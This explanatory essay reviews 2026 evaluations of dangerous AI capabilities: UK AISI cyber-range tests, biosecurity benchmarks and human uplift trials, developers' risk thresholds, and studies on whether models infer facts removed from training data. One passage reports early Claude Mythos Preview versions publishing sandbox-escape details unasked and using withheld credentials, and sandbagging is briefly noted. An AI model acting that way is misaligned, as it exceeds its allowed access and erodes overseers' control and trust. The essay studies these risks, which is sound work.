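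The restriction also loosened fairly quickly. In October 2026 Anthropic opened an expanded programme in which security professionals who qualify can apply for one of three levels of access, with fewer of their requests blocked. The programme includes a later model in the same line, Claude Mythos 5.1.

### Independent tests by the UK AI Security Institute

Outsiders could check little of what Anthropic reported in April. More than 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired, so publishing the details would have helped attackers. Carlini and colleagues instead published cryptographic fingerprints of some of their findings. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a document. Once Anthropic releases the document, anyone can check that it matches the fingerprint. This makes it hard to invent findings later, but readers can't verify the findings until Anthropic releases the documents.

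The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran its own tests. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* begins with "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025, but Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time.

An exercise like this tests one skill at a time, but a real attack may need dozens of steps across several computers. To test this, AISI had built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, where an attack takes 32 steps from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimated that a person would need about 20 hours to complete them. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged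 16. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached AISI's compute limit, so it could probably do better with more compute.

The network was also an easy target because nobody was defending it, it lacked common security tools, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one. The model failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site.

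About a month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. With so few attempts, luck alone could explain the increase from three successes to six on The Last Ones. The successes on Cooling Tower matter more, since no model had completed that network before.

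AISI then built harder networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) covers the hardest of them, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed, while an older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did.

| Simulated network | Tested model | Reported | Complete successes |
|---|---|---|---|
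| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Newer version of Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | None |
| Cooling Tower | Newer version of Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

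Twelve successes out of 12 is a small sample, but if the model's true success rate on this network were below about 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost only $168. Given just a goal, the models reached it by forming hypotheses, testing them and building their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier networks.

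Zorz also lists AISI's substantial caveats. OpenAI's safeguards were off. The network had automatic protection, but no security team was watching it and nobody responded to the break-in. The network was small, had no real users, and ran entirely on the company's own machines, which is unusual today. A set-up mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

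The lack of a security team on AISI's network may matter most. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the model with GPT-5.6 Sol on separate skills. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% in finding and exploiting flaws, up from GPT-5.6 Sol's 85%, and 100% in simulated attacks on networks, up from 94%. In evasion, which presumably means avoiding detection, it scored 52%, compared with 51% for the older model. An attacker needs evasion, the skill that hardly improved, when defenders are watching.

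OpenAI's safety policy defines a "Critical" level of hacking ability, which a model reaches if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help. The second is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had classified GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at "High".

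AISI thinks its results support the Critical rating for both newer models. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. The two findings are compatible if "hardened" covers everything from a carefully configured but unguarded network to one with a skilled team defending it. The evidence for the Critical rating is much stronger for unguarded networks than for defended ones.

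### How much of this was unforeseen

AI models' ability to hack was foreseeable. AISI has tracked it since 2023, first with questions in a chat window, then with hacking exercises, and later with simulated networks. DARPA, the American defence research agency, had run a competition for automated hacking systems about ten years earlier. Testers already knew to look for this danger, so they didn't have to search through thousands of combinations of subjects to find it.

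In April, AISI wrote that networks without defences would soon be too easy a test to distinguish the best models from one another, and that future models would be even more capable.

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, and the OpenAI models solved it the first time they tried. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete: "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." He wrote this on social media afterwards, and a numerical forecast that AISI had recorded beforehand would be more useful. But I find the remark believable, because people don't usually spend five months building a test they expect to be obsolete on its first day.

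GPT-5.6 Sol's failures show why it is hard to predict when a dangerous ability will appear. If AISI had tested only that model, it could easily have concluded that well-configured networks were safe for some time. Every attempt on Zero Energy failed, so averaging across many attempts would not have helped. AISI might have seen a trend by measuring how far each model got before failing, as it did with the 32 steps of The Last Ones.

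There is weaker evidence that the size of the April jump surprised Anthropic. The company's comment about Opus 4.6 the previous month described what that model could do at the time, not what the next one would do. Still, the comment shows how quickly an accurate description of the best model can mislead readers about its successor.

Anthropic is more explicit about another surprise, the behavior of early versions of Mythos Preview inside the company. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to escape from a sealed-off computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It did both, and then, without being asked, posted details of its escape method on several public websites. In other cases, early versions used passwords and other credentials that staff had deliberately kept from them. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions,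 and admits that it did not know how risky these versions were when it first let staff use them.

The company had tested the model's behaviour during training, but its automated tests poorly imitated the long working sessions on networked computers where the trouble occurred. The early versions also did better than Opus 4.6 on tests that isolated a model's tendencies, but they were more dangerous because they could do more when they misbehaved, and because staff trusted them with harder work and checked on them less often. I think this is a better example of an unforeseen danger than the hacking itself, since it came from a capable model in a situation that the tests left out, and nobody had thought to ask about that combination.

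Anthropic reports seeing no comparably severe misbehaviour from the final version, but it does not think the tendency has disappeared completely. It advised its partners not to use the model where a reckless action would be hard to undo.

### What outsiders learn from developers' reports

Anthropic didn't have to publish any of these incidents, some of which are embarrassing, and it deserves credit for doing so. But the public still relies heavily on developers to disclose dangerous abilities. A company might play down an incident to protect its reputation. It might also have reasons to stress how powerful its model is, since customers may be impressed by the same account that alarms a government.

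Independent tests reduce this problem but don't remove it. AISI needed OpenAI's cooperation to switch off the safeguards of an unreleased OpenAI model. It hopes to run the Zero Energy tests on other companies' models in future, so the lack of results for them is not evidence either way about whether they could break in.

Reports of what people do with a model are even harder for outsiders to check, because only the developer can see the conversations. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that over 30 days it had seen about 35 potentially concerning biological research efforts among users of its models. It said it was uncertain what these users intended.

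That uncertainty is hard to avoid with dual-use knowledge. Anthropic faces a similar problem when it monitors Mythos Preview for hacking. It sorts requests into three groups: those that are almost never innocent, those that are sometimes innocent but could do serious damage, and those that are usually innocent but could still do harm. It can do this without knowing anything about who made the request.

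Some or all of the 35 efforts may have been ordinary research, so the figure is not a count of people trying to make weapons. It could also be too low, because someone with bad intentions might hide the purpose of their questions or use an open-weight model instead. The figure also depends on how Anthropic defined "potentially concerning". A company that used a narrower definition, or didn't look at all, could report a lower number with the same users.

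The report shows that biological work serious enough to worry a developer occurs in ordinary use, not only in tests. A leading model could plausibly help with such work. Experts who examined Mythos Preview for Anthropic found that it was good at drawing together published research, potentially from several fields, but poor at planning anything new. The company concluded that it might save even specialists substantial time. A count of concerning efforts doesn't measure how much, if at all, a model helped the people behind them.

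## Tests of known hazards and trials with people

To find out how much a model helps, researchers can question the model itself, or they can give it to some people but not others and compare how they do. Questioning the model is much cheaper, so most of the evidence on biological weapons starts with a test score. Getting from a score to a real danger takes several more claims:

1. The model answered from knowledge, not by guessing well or remembering the test.
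2. That knowledge is close to the dangerous subject, which test writers usually avoid.
3. Someone who wants to cause harm can get the knowledge out of the model and tell good advice from bad.
4. They can follow the advice with real equipment.
5. They would have done worse without the model.

Any of these can be false. Even if all five are true, the person still needs materials and has to avoid getting caught.

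### What question sets measure

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced multiple-choice questions for measuring dangerous knowledge in AI models and testing methods of removing it. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) set has about 1,270 questions on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026). The questions cover knowledge close to what a weapon maker would need, because publishing questions about the weapons themselves would also be hazardous. A model that scores well was probably trained on much of the literature that also contains the dangerous material, but its score doesn't prove that it learned that material.

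The score may not show that the model knows biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% on the biology part, compared with 25% for random guessing. People who write test questions often qualify the right answer more carefully than the wrong ones, which makes it longer.

This shortcut changes how scores should be interpreted. Suppose a model has learned a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest, with a share *g* of its guesses correct. Its score is then *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*. A model that scores 70% has learned 60% of the answers if it guesses at random, but only 44% if it picks the longest answer whenever it is unsure. The shortcut matters even more when developers try to remove knowledge. If a model's score falls to 46%, someone who assumes random guessing will conclude that it retains 28% of the answers, when it may retain none. O'Brien and colleagues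 therefore also used questions that models could not answer from the choices alone.

Public questions can also end up in training data. In a 2026 trial, some participants found questions from two other public tests online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on one of those tests early. Private questions avoid this problem. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test built on 21 experimental results that seven academics had not yet shared publicly. The model estimates how likely each experiment is to support a given hypothesis.

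The Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025) is harder to game than WMDP. It asks about practical laboratory methods and how to troubleshoot failed experiments. Each question presents four to ten statements, and the test-taker must select all the correct ones and no others. Four statements allow 16 selections and ten allow 1,024, so a guess is rarely right.

Virologists averaged about 22% on the test, even though they could use the internet and the questions matched their specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored about 44%, and METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports that o3 outperformed 94% of the experts. But each expert had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not ask colleagues, whereas people solving problems in a laboratory usually have more time and can ask for help.

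The test is also a limited measure of danger. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so it measures relevant knowledge rather than the ability to carry out an attack. Of the test's 279 questions, 172 need images, so a text-only score covers 107, which makes scores from different reports hard to compare.

o3 already beat nearly all the experts in early 2025, so a higher score from a newer model adds little new information. In August 2026, Anthropic wrote that its Claude Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give operational support on others.

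Other tests still find clear weaknesses. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real research projects up to the point where the laboratory had to choose its next experiment. The agents interpreted earlier results well, but the best two met only about 41% of the criteria for a good next step. The criteria came from what the laboratory actually did, so an agent may have lost marks for a different choice that was just as good. Similarly, the UK AI Security Institute found that the models it tested had become better at biology questions but still struggled to carry a DNA design through from start to finish, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026).

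### The first trials with people

For RAND's 2024 report *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest divided 36 people into 12 teams that played attackers and wrote plans. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two chatbots. Experts rated how workable the plans were. Teams with one chatbot scored slightly below the internet-only teams and teams with the other scored slightly above them, but neither difference was statistically significant. With so few teams, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The chatbots also refused some requests, so the study partly measured how well their safeguards worked.

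OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, also from 2024, was a larger study. It tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students, giving some only the internet and others the internet plus GPT-4. On a ten-point scale, answers from the groups with GPT-4 were more accurate by 0.88 points among the biologists and 0.25 among the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. OpenAI used a research version of the model that was less likely to refuse, which removed one of the problems with the RAND study.

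These were reasonable first attempts, but the models they tested are now obsolete. Both studies also judged what people wrote, and someone can write a convincing plan without being able to carry it out.

### Novices at a desk

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people much more time and access to several leading models from mid-2025. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 people, who had scientific training and could program, usually did one long computer task each, with or without AI. People had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

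People with AI did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks. Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, or roughly three and a half times. The study's best-known result, that AI made novices 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices averaged 5% with the internet and 28% with AI, compared with 22% for experts. Novices with AI also beat experts on two of the other three tests that had expert scores. On the remaining test, in molecular biology, they scored 25% and experts scored 33%.

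Many of these were test questions that the models could answer well on their own, so a novice could do well by passing on what a model wrote. This still matters for security, because someone can get an answer without understanding it. But that isn't the same as learning virology, and such a person may not know what to do when an experiment goes wrong.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the people with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. They conclude that the safeguards did little to reduce dangerous use. That goes further than the evidence, since people may have had difficulties they didn't mention. The static tests also mostly covered dual-use laboratory work, which a model might reasonably discuss with anyone.

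### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far in a real laboratory. Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Most were undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

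Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks included measuring liquids accurately, growing cells, and producing a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes. Staff set the goals and taught safety but gave no instructions on how to do the work. The models ran without their usual safety filters. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

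The main question was how many people would complete all three core tasks. Hardly anyone did.

| Completed the core tasks | Internet alone | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Average forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

This result is far too imprecise to show that AI doesn't help novices, though people sometimes cite it as proof. With two more successes, the AI group would have been ahead. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues calculate that, because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

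The partial results look more favorable to the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner.

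The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. For 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group completed the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who gets an early start on a task is more likely to reach every later step in it.

The researchers combined results from all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned comparison. A modest benefit seems most likely, at least for novices using models from mid-2025.

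Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Belief that AI was helping fell among participants with access to AI and rose among those without it.

### Whether hands-on skill is the bottleneck

Many biologists think that facts matter less in making biological weapons than tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that are hard to write down. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that a lack of it limited even well-funded weapons programmes. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and members with scientific training, yet its biological attacks in the 1990s failed. If facts were the main obstacle, these groups should have done better.

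Active Site's trial seems to support this view. The participants had a well-equipped laboratory and about 150 hours to use it, but roughly 94% did not complete the core tasks. YouTube's popularity also makes sense if people needed to watch someone do the work.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. They write for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that also helped run the desk study. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to carry out a written procedure in weeks or months, but needs years to learn to diagnose an undocumented failure. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills.

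As evidence, they cite the 7,500 students who take part each year in iGEM, a competition in engineering living things. But students usually have teachers, and someone secretly making a weapon may not. Active Site's internet group is better evidence for their case. More than half of these novices learned to grow cells without a teacher or AI, though the researchers had expected the task to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge.

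A closer look at the trial also weakens the idea that people failed only because they lacked manual skill. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks, focusing on a task that began with a planning step at the computer, where AI should have been most useful. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials but only 12 completed the task, so the other 44 seemed to have failed at the bench.

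However, many people had requested several options, including the right one, and then used a wrong one. Others chose the wrong method. Only 29 people took a workable plan into the laboratory on their last attempt. Up to 41% of them succeeded, compared with 21% under the original count. In many cases the models had given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

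This is good evidence that wrong advice held people back, but 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan still failed, so hands-on skill may have mattered too. The 41% success rate in this group may also be higher than other people would achieve with a workable plan, because people who plan carefully may also work more carefully. Models can improve at planning much faster than people can gain experience, so a repeat of the trial with current models would probably find a larger benefit.

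### Whether a search engine would do as well

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds beyond what people could do without it. If a search engine gives an attacker the same help, removing the knowledge from the model would achieve little. All four trials address marginal risk because their comparison groups could use the internet.

The best evidence that search is enough comes from the two 2024 studies and the main result of the Active Site trial. A long virology task in the desk study also supports this. Zhang and colleagues gave participants the key scientific paper, and the advantage of AI disappeared. Those without AI scored 58% and those with it scored 53%. Perhaps much of the model's value lies in finding the right source, so people who already have it gain little. The result is uncertain, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models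 refused to answer.

Novices in the rest of the desk study, however, had plenty of time to search and still got only about 5% of the answers right. The information may have been online, but they couldn't find it or didn't recognise it when they did. Anthropic goes further, saying its assessments show that Fable 5 could give a malicious person capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". Anthropic is judging its own product, but it would be surprising for a company to say this if it weren't true.

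The baseline for comparison is also changing. Both 2026 trials had to block the AI summaries that search engines now show, so "the internet alone" means an internet that most people no longer use. An attacker who can't use the newest model may use an older or open-weight one, and each new model may add only a little risk compared with those. But if developers always compare a model with the one before it, many small increases can add up to a large one that no comparison shows. A fixed baseline, such as a search engine without AI, is better for measuring the total.

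How much a model helps also depends on who is using it. Novices are the largest group, but people with some training may gain more because they can ask better questions and notice mistakes. In OpenAI's 2024 study, biologists improved more than three times as much as students, although chance could explain the difference. Real use is another reason to study trained people, since all five cases of worrying biological research with Claude that Anthropic described in September 2026 involved scientists (Gounder 2026, *Anthropic report*). GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, by someone who worked on the Active Site trial, recommends starting pilot trials with experts now because expert trials will be much harder to run.

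### Why a low score proves less than a high one

One clear success on a test shows that a model has an ability, but a failure may only mean that the testers elicited the ability poorly. Suppose the testers initially think a model is equally likely to have a dangerous ability or to lack it. Their test reveals the ability 60% of the time if the model has it, and the model passes by luck 5% of the time if it doesn't. A pass then raises the chance that the model has the ability to 92%, while a fail lowers it only to 30%. If the testers improve their methods until the test reveals the ability 95% of the time, a fail lowers the chance to 5%.

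Nobody knows the true detection rate for real tests, but there are signs that it can be low. Reilly and colleagues found that a one-sentence hint could show that agents had the knowledge they needed for a decision they had got wrong. In the desk study, models working alone often outscored the people using them. On the molecular biology test, the best model got 49%, almost twice the novices' average. Anyone who looked only at the novices' scores would have underestimated how much the model could help a more skilled user. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine.

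Refusals can also hide ability. Zhang and colleagues scored a refusal as zero in one of their tests, so a model that knew the answer but refused to give it looked the same as one that didn't know it. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

High scores can also mislead if a test has shortcuts. The calculation above assumes that a model without the ability rarely passes. If such a model could pass half the time by picking long answers or remembering leaked questions, a pass would raise the chance that a model has the ability only from 50% to about 55%. Even on a good test, a high score is strong evidence that the model has the knowledge but much weaker evidence that a person could use that knowledge in a laboratory.

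### How developers turn results into decisions

Under Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks, a model reached one threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. In May 2025 the company said it "could not rule out" that Claude Opus 4 had reached this threshold, and released the model with stricter protections as a precaution. Zhang and colleagues note that the company's own trials with novices contributed to this decision. In one trial, people with the model scored about 2.5 times as high on a planning task as people with only the internet, although the groups were small.

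This required proof of safety, which is sensible if a failed test proves little. But safeguards that cover everything a company can't rule out will also block a lot of ordinary research. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic reduced by about 85% the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked. The model still refused dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

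Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has put less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also lists an update to the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons.

Anthropic now distinguishes two levels of capability. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It also judged, again with some uncertainty, that the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 gives limited help to people who couldn't otherwise make such weapons.

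The CB-1 judgement can be consistent with the Active Site trial, which found no clear benefit on its main measure. The trial tested models from more than a year earlier, and saying a model "could meaningfully help" is a weaker claim than saying it made a detectable difference among 153 beginners. It would be more worrying than this difference in findings if a company treated the trial as proof that its current models were safe.

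Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, also stayed below CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams of experts worked on two scenarios, about viruses that infect bacteria and about rare earths. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without the model, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in 16 hours without it. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

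These results suggest that the model saves experts a lot of time on reading and analysis but doesn't replace their judgement. They are weaker evidence than a randomised trial would give, since participants can only guess how they would have done without the model. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably falls short of CB-2, but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have reached it. The complaint is fair, because if nobody states in advance which score would change the decision, a company can always argue that the latest increase was too small.

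Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two releases of the same model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. This lets the company keep a model available even if it concludes that some people could use it to cause harm, provided that the safeguards work and it chooses the right applicants.

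Trials rarely finish in time to inform such decisions. Active Site's participants stopped work in August 2025, and the results came out in February 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic had both released newer models before the eight weeks were over. GovAI recommends running a trial about every six months to check whether test scores still predict what people can do, and urges companies to build their safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them.

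## Experiments on inferring what the corpus leaves out

Developers would need fewer trials if they could stop a model from learning dangerous material. The obvious way is to delete every document that states it, but this achieves little if the model can piece the material together from hints in other documents.

Researchers call this ability out-of-context reasoning. A model uses facts learned in training, and not present in the prompt, to reach a conclusion that no training document states. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) traces the idea to a 2023 experiment by Berglund and colleagues, who fine-tuned a model on descriptions of Pangolin, a fictional chatbot that speaks German. When they prompted the model as Pangolin, it answered in German. But the training text had stated that Pangolin speaks German, so the experiment didn't show that a model could infer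 a fact the text left out.

### The unnamed city

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model can infer what its training data leaves out. (Roger Grosse, who warned about misuse in areas that AGI systems weren't designed for, is a coauthor.) They gave Paris a meaningless code name, "City 50337", and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements of its distance and direction from other cities. One statement gave its distance from Sydney as 16,900 km.

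A single distance only places the city somewhere on a huge circle around Sydney. A second distance narrows this to the two points where the circles cross, and a third is usually enough to identify the right one. The researchers used only cities at least 2,000 km away, so no close neighbour would reveal the answer. They also added small errors to the distances so the model couldn't match them to figures it had memorised.

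They then asked about City 50337 with none of the distances in the prompt, and the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. They did the same for São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. On average, GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time, compared with the 20% expected if it had learned only which five cities were involved and guessed among them. It also gave a 57% probability to the right local food when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. The new training data never mentioned food, so the model must have linked the code name to what it already knew about the place.

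The other four tasks used coins and arithmetic.

| Task | What the training examples contained | What the model had to infer | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions to known cities | Which city a code name stands for | Right 56% of the time |
| Coins | Single coin flips | How biased each coin is | Low accuracy, but a detectable lean towards the right answer |
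| Functions | Single inputs and outputs of 19 arithmetic rules | The rule itself | Right for most simple rules, weak on more complex ones |
| Mixture of functions | Outputs from two rules with no names | Which two of five rules | Poor, but better than guessing |
| Parity | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s are odd or even | Each hidden value | 80% probability on the right value |

The coin task shows how much weak evidence a model can combine. It takes at least 122 flips to tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time, even if you accept a 10% chance of error. The models often gave the wrong answer, but for 22 of the 24, the researchers could tell from the probabilities which coin the model had trained on.

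Performance fell as the hidden structure grew more complicated. The models could learn a rule like "add 14", and even "add 883", but they struggled with rules that mixed multiplication and addition. They were only slightly better than the baseline at applying one inferred rule to the result of another. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the researchers compared them, so the ability may grow with scale, though outsiders don't know how else the two models differ.

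Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the same examples directly into GPT-3.5's prompt. The model did worse on every task than it did after training on them, and it essentially failed on the cities, coins and parity tasks. Since it struggles even with the examples in its prompt, the trained model probably works out the answer gradually during training, where nobody can observe the process, rather than by recalling examples when someone asks the question.

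The comparison was uneven because fine-tuning used thousands of examples and the researchers didn't let the model reason in writing about the examples in its prompt. A current model that could write out its reasoning would probably identify Paris from a few distances.

### How far the puzzle resembles a filtered corpus

The city experiment shows that a model can know something that no document in its corpus states, so safety claims that assume otherwise are wrong. It is much weaker evidence of how often this would happen with real hazards, because the puzzle was easier in several ways.

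The hints were plentiful and all in the same format. A filtered corpus might contain a dozen hints, scattered among billions of unrelated documents under different names. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge this difference, but add that the greater variety of pretraining data might also help a model draw such inferences.

A more important difference is that GPT-3.5 had already learned about Paris in pretraining, including where it is and what people eat there, so fine-tuning only had to attach a new label to an existing concept. The same is true of "add 14". A developer who removes a dangerous method from the corpus also removes the concept, so the model would have to build it from parts.

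A dangerous method also has more details to infer than a name does. If ten details were missing and a model recovered each one independently 56% of the time, it would get all ten right about three times in 1,000. Someone able to check each detail could keep asking until the model got it right, but a novice wouldn't know which ones were wrong.

Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of 2024 were unlikely to infer what their training data left out in situations that matter for safety. That was a reasonable conclusion from their results, but models have changed a great deal since then.

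### Joining two facts

A simpler test, of what researchers call two-hop reasoning, uses just two facts that share a middle term. To answer "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", a model has to recall that Russ married Hay, then that Hay was born in a city called Showing. Hay is the middle term, as blood changes were in Swanson's work on undiscovered public knowledge, where they linked fish oil to Raynaud's disease.

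Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, invented 693 such chains so that no model could have seen the answers before. They fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on the separate facts. For 450 of the chains, they also included the joined answers as examples. On the other 243, the models could recall each fact and usually join them if allowed to write out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

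The researchers tried two fixes, but neither helped. They trained the model to store the facts in the right order, because a model processes text through a sequence of layers and can't use the second fact if it is stored in an earlier layer than the first. They also trained the model to represent the middle person, Hay, internally before answering.

They suspect that a model learns "Hay" separately as the answer to one question and as the starting point of another. If the two internal representations don't match, the first step produces something the second can't use. Writing the name down avoids this problem because the model then reads it like any other word.

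Models could, however, join facts that had appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They also had some success when one fact was invented and the other was real. For example, after learning that a fictional woman's favourite programming language was Scala, a model could sometimes name the creator of her favourite language. Models answered about 20% of these questions correctly. They recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time, so they would have answered about 64% correctly if they had always joined the facts when they recalled both.

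Whether documents bring facts together may matter even more in pretraining. For *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), Karmim, Martí and colleagues trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models got 97% of single facts right but could answer almost no questions that required combining facts, such as "When was this person's closest friend born?" The researchers then added text combining facts about some of the people to the training data. With the best mixture, accuracy on new questions about those people rose to 76%. For people who had appeared only in separate biographies, it stayed at 1% or 2% under all nine methods tested.

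This is encouraging for filtering because it suggests that removing the documents that connect two topics might keep a model from connecting them. But the largest of these models had only 774 million parameters, and the invented biographies were much tidier than real text. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether long natural documents, which routinely mention related facts side by side, would have the same effect as their added examples.

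Some models that are somewhat larger also fail. *Physics of Language Models* gave 8-billion-parameter models the birth years of three people, then stated that each of three other people shared a birth year with one of them. When asked for the birth year of someone in the second group, the best models were right about half the time, while guessing would be right a third of the time. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage over guessing. The facts were in the prompt, which should have made the task easier.

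The same study recommends adding examples of such reasoning to pretraining data early. Developers who want more capable models have a reason to follow this advice, so the weakness may not last, even in small models. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) found that models can learn this kind of reasoning, although the amount of training data they need grows exponentially with the number of facts they must combine.

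### Whether newer models do better

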